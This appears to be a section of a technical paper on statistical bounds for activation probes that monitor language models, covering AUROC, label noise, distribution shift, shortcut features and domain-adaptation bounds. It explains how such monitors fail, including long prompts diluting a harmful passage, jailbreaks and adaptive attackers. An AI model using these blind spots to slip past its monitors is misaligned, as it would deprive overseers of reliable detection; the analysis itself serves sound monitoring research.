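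A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that 1% of negative examples score higher than every positive one and that the probe separates all the others perfectly. On a balanced task, the error rate can be 0.5% and the AUROC is 0.99, but every threshold with a false-positive rate below 1% misses all the positive examples. A probe with a badly placed threshold can also have an AUROC of 1 and an error rate of 50%.

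Tyagi and Heimersheim found a case in which adding negative training examples raised probes' AUROC but lowered their recall at a 1% false-positive rate. They trained spam probes on emails, using one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negative ones or all 1,750 available. For the five best types of probe, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC on emails by 0.045 and recall by 0.093. On a separate dataset of text messages, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.

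An average error rate is especially uninformative when one class is rare. With 340 negative examples and one positive, a classifier that always answers "negative" has an error rate of only 0.3%. Separate bounds on each class's error rate, each using half of δ, are better because they show how little the data can establish about missed positives. Even if a classifier detects all of ten held-out positives, the data only limit its miss rate to at most 26% with 95% confidence.

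Monitoring a popular product requires a very low false-positive rate, because even a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms a day on a million harmless prompts. 2,000 examples are too few to certify that rate. If 1,000 of them are negative and a held-out test finds no false positives among them, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.30%. With 2,000 negatives and no false positives, the limit would be 0.15%, and reaching 0.1% would take 2,995.

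The PAC-Bayesian bound needs far more data. With 2,000 negative examples, it can't limit the false-positive rate to less than 0.37%, even with no training errors and zero divergence between the posterior and the prior. With margins of 0.1 and equal variances, certifying a rate of 0.1% for the randomised probe takes about 940,000 negative examples.

AUROC is easier to bound. We can pair each positive example with a different negative one and treat the difference between their activations, x⁺ − x⁻, as a single example with label +1. A weight vector misclassifies this difference exactly when it ranks the pair wrongly. The pairs are independent because no example appears twice, so the same theorem bounds the chance of a wrong ranking, which is 1 minus the AUROC. With 1,000 pairs, the bound for the randomised probe is about 16% if the original examples have margins of 0.1 and the parts of x⁺ and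 x⁻ perpendicular to the weight vector are also perpendicular to each other. As before, doubling this gives a bound for the fixed probe.

### Labels and the intended concept

The risk is the rate at which the probe disagrees with the labels. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the probe's error rate against the truth can be up to η higher than the risk. People can estimate η by checking a random sample of the labels. Suppose they find 4 mistakes in 200 labels, and a held-out test finds 8 disagreements in 400. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two estimates, the upper limits are 5.0% for η and 3.9% for the risk, so the error rate against the truth is at most 8.9% with 95% confidence.

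This check assumes that a true label exists and that the checker can recognise it. Language models often supply the labels for the concepts that monitoring probes target. In Checkervarty's test data, GPT-4o decided whether a situation was high-stakes. For harmful replies and for replies that follow instructions, two language models had to agree with each example's intended label, and a manual check covered 30–40% of these examples. A bound for a probe trained on the high-stakes labels would limit the probe's disagreement with GPT-4o.

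Labels with the same name can also come from different sources. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) combines nine collections of essays by language learners, all labelled on the same European proficiency scale. In some collections, the label is the rounded average of three raters' scores. In another, it comes from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs. In yet another, it is based on the course the student attended rather than on the essay.

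Chance adds another complication when a probe predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The model samples its answers, so it may get the same question right 70% of the time. A label based on one answer is then partly a coin flip, and even the best probe disagrees with it 30% of the time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of one response from the model's expected accuracy on the question. If s is the stated probability of a correct answer and μ the expected accuracy, the expected squared error against a single response is

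(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term comes from the sampling alone. Among questions where the sampled answer was wrong, the expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

Whether a probe predicts one answer's correctness or expected accuracy matters if the aim is to find out what a model can do. Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a mathematics question would be correct. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.154 when they used perfect knowledge of one answer's correctness, and 0.013 when they used a probe trained on expected accuracy. A bound for a probe with single-answer labels is valid for the next answer, but not for the model's ability. Sampling several answers per question gives labels for a bound on ability.

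### Evidence on changed data

All these problems can arise even when the probe is applied only to data like its training data, but in use it is often applied to other data as well. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They kept long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and automated attacks for testing only. Existing probe designs did not generalise well from short prompts to long ones. Training on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results.

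Averaging over tokens fails partly because long prompts dilute a harmful passage. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +1 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In a 200-token prompt the average is +0.45, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt the average is −0.09, so the probe misses the same passage. This can happen even if every vector in the training set of short prompts had a wide margin.

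Kramár and colleagues mostly solved the problem of input length by replacing the average with a maximum over tokens or short windows. They say that jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remain only partly solved, and that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. Such attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the probe behaves, so no bound that assumes a fixed distribution can cover them. As a practical remedy, they passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The probe and language model together had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

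The essay study is a cleaner test of the gap because it uses the same kinds of probe under both conditions. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan took 6,049 essays in seven languages and trained linear and non-linear probes on activations from seven embedding models, which turn text into vectors. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. They held out a random fifth of the essays in one condition and a whole collection at a time in the other.

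The probes' average agreement was 0.587 on the random fifth and 0.379 on unseen collections, a fall of 35%. (The paper gives 37.9%, which does not match these averages.) A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Linear regression probes on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.531 to 0.248, below the baseline's 0.336.

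The scores probably fell because the probes had partly learned to recognise the collections. In the Italian collection, for example, 775 of the 806 essays belong to two neighbouring levels, so a probe that recognises Italian can predict the level well from the language alone. Some of the fall may come from the measure itself, since agreement scores tend to be lower when a test set covers few levels. But the baseline was scored on the same test sets, so this can't explain why the probes lost most of their lead over it.

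Checkervarty's experiments show that the size of the gap depends on the concept. The probes used activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, and four other language models generated the synthetic training conversations. Each concept was tested on four to six kinds of conversation. For instance, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a supplied document or adding embellishments. The table gives the AUROC first for probes trained on the test distribution, then for probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

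| Concept | Same distribution | Other kinds, synthetic | Other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last column shows that for one of the three concepts, a probe trained on a single kind of real conversation does little better than chance on the other kinds. The first column alone would suggest that the three concepts are equally easy.

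More data of the same type does not close this gap. When the generating models were given only a definition of instruction-following and one example, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on the test conversations, even with 590 training examples. Increasing the number of training examples, m, would have tightened a bound on the synthetic distribution without making the probe more useful.

Examples of the missing kinds help much more. For every concept, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a kind were typically enough to achieve half of the possible improvement on that kind. Checkervarty also cites Kirch and colleagues (2026), who concluded that closing such a gap "may require substantially more diverse training distributions". Anyone with labelled conversations of several kinds can check for this before deployment by training on one kind and testing on the rest.

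### Wide margins on the wrong feature

A probe can have wide margins because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data. Suppose all activations have length 1 and contain two relevant features. The intended feature is +0.05 for positive examples and −0.05 for negative ones. A second feature, perhaps the style of whichever model wrote the positive examples, is +0.194 for positive examples and −0.194 for negative ones. The difference between the class means points mostly along the second feature, and a probe in the direction of that difference has a margin of 0.2 on every training example.

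With 2,000 examples, the bound on the randomised probe's risk is 6.1%. A probe that used only the intended feature would have margins of 0.05 and a bound of 35.0%. Choosing the probe with the lower bound therefore means choosing the shortcut, which is the correct choice on the training distribution.

Suppose that when the probe is used, the style is unrelated to the label. Half of the examples combine the features as before, and the probe classifies them correctly. In the other half, the second feature has the opposite sign, so the margin is −0.175 and the probe is wrong. Its error rate is 50%, while the probe with the weaker bound makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover this distribution.

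This is a separate question from whether the network uses what a probe finds. The probe would fail even if the network relied on both features.

Better training data can remove some shortcuts. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies in Checkervarty's study pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores no better than chance. Pairing training data in the same way would stop topic from predicting the label, but would not remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

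### Domain-adaptation bounds

Some bounds allow for a change of distribution. They use labelled examples from a source distribution S and unlabelled examples from a target distribution T, where the probe will be used. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) includes an early bound of this kind from Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Under this bound, a classifier's risk on T is at most its risk on S plus two terms. The first measures the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often a pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. The second is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier can achieve.

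This bound is useless for most probes because it depends on the pair of probes whose rate of disagreement differs most between source and target. If there are more dimensions than examples and the activations are linearly independent, some pair of linear probes agrees on every source example and disagrees on every target example. The estimated difference is then as large as possible, even if the source and target distributions are identical.

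The PAC-Bayesian versions use average disagreement under the posterior instead. Let d(Q) be the rate at which two draws from Q disagree (D in the C-bound), and e(Q) the rate at which both are wrong. Then

R(Q) = ½d(Q) + e(Q),

because a disagreement means that exactly one of the two draws is wrong. For the Gaussian posterior, an example with margin γ contributes 2Φ(rγ)Φ(−rγ) to d and Φ(−rγ)² to e. The first expression is the same for γ and −γ, so calculating d takes no labels.

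Subtracting this identity for S from the one for T gives the bound that *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* derives as an improvement on the 2013 result:

R_T(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + ½|d_T(Q) − d_S(Q)| + |e_T(Q) − e_S(Q)|.

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the first two terms, but estimating the last term requires target labels. The original version had a different final term, which depended on the best possible posterior for the target and also could not be estimated without target labels.

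Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, multiply the source error by a factor instead of adding a correction:

R_T(Q) ≤ ½d_T(Q) + β e_S(Q) + η.

Here β is the largest ratio of target to source probability for any labelled example that can occur in the source. η is the probability of target examples that cannot occur in the source, multiplied by the highest error rate any classifier could have on them. A more general version replaces the largest ratio with an average, which helps if the ratio is very large only for rare examples. Unlike the final term of the 2013 bound, β and η do not depend on the trained probe, but computing them also generally requires target labels.

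Both bounds are correct for the shortcut example with r = 13, but almost all of the risk is in terms that a user without target labels cannot estimate. The source risk of the randomised probe is 0.5% and half the difference in disagreement is 0.3%, so the user would see a total of 0.8%. The term the user cannot estimate is 48.9%, which brings the sum to the true risk of 49.7%. In the 2016 bound, ½d_T is 0.8%, the term with β is practically zero, and η can be as high as 50%.

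Covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but each input keeps its label, is an exception. Unlabelled examples from both distributions are then enough, in principle, to estimate β and η. The shortcut example is a covariate shift in which half of the target activations combine the two features in a way that never occurs in training. Comparing the features one at a time would not reveal the shift, because each feature has the same distribution in training and target data. Estimating probability ratios in thousands of dimensions is much harder than training a probe, so this exception seems unlikely to yield a guarantee in practice.

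The terms that need no target labels can still serve as a warning. Since e_T cannot be negative, the randomised probe's target risk is at least ½d_T. If disagreement is much higher on new activations than on the training data, the distribution of activations has changed. Low disagreement shows only that the new activations lie far from the decision boundary, possibly on the wrong side.

The finite-sample versions of both bounds also include a divergence term, which for disagreement is r², as in the C-bound. This term has little effect for d_T, since unlabelled activations are easy to collect. With r = 13 and 100,000 activations, it is less than 0.2% of the sample size.

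These bounds have been more successful as training objectives. Germain and colleagues tested two algorithms on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, training on 2,000 labelled reviews of one product type and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the error rate was 23.1% for a support vector machine without adaptation, 20.8% for the algorithm based on the 2013 bound and 20.0% for the one based on the 2016 bound. Neither result is a certificate, because the first algorithm omits the term that needs target labels, and the second omits η and treats β as a setting to tune.

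### A few labels from the new source

A small labelled sample from the target distribution gives an ordinary held-out bound, which avoids all the terms that nobody can estimate. If the fixed probe makes no errors on 59 independent target examples, its target risk is at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever data it was trained on. Collecting this sample takes far less effort than justifying an assumption about β or η. A probe that monitors several kinds of input needs a separate sample for each kind, with δ divided among the samples.

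Such a sample covers only the sources already identified. For a claim about unseen sources, the examples are again dependent, because the independent unit is now the source. Suppose someone tests a finished probe on nine new collections of essays, drawn at random from all the collections it might be used on, and it does well on every one. With 95% confidence, it would do badly on at most 28% of all such collections, however many essays each contains.
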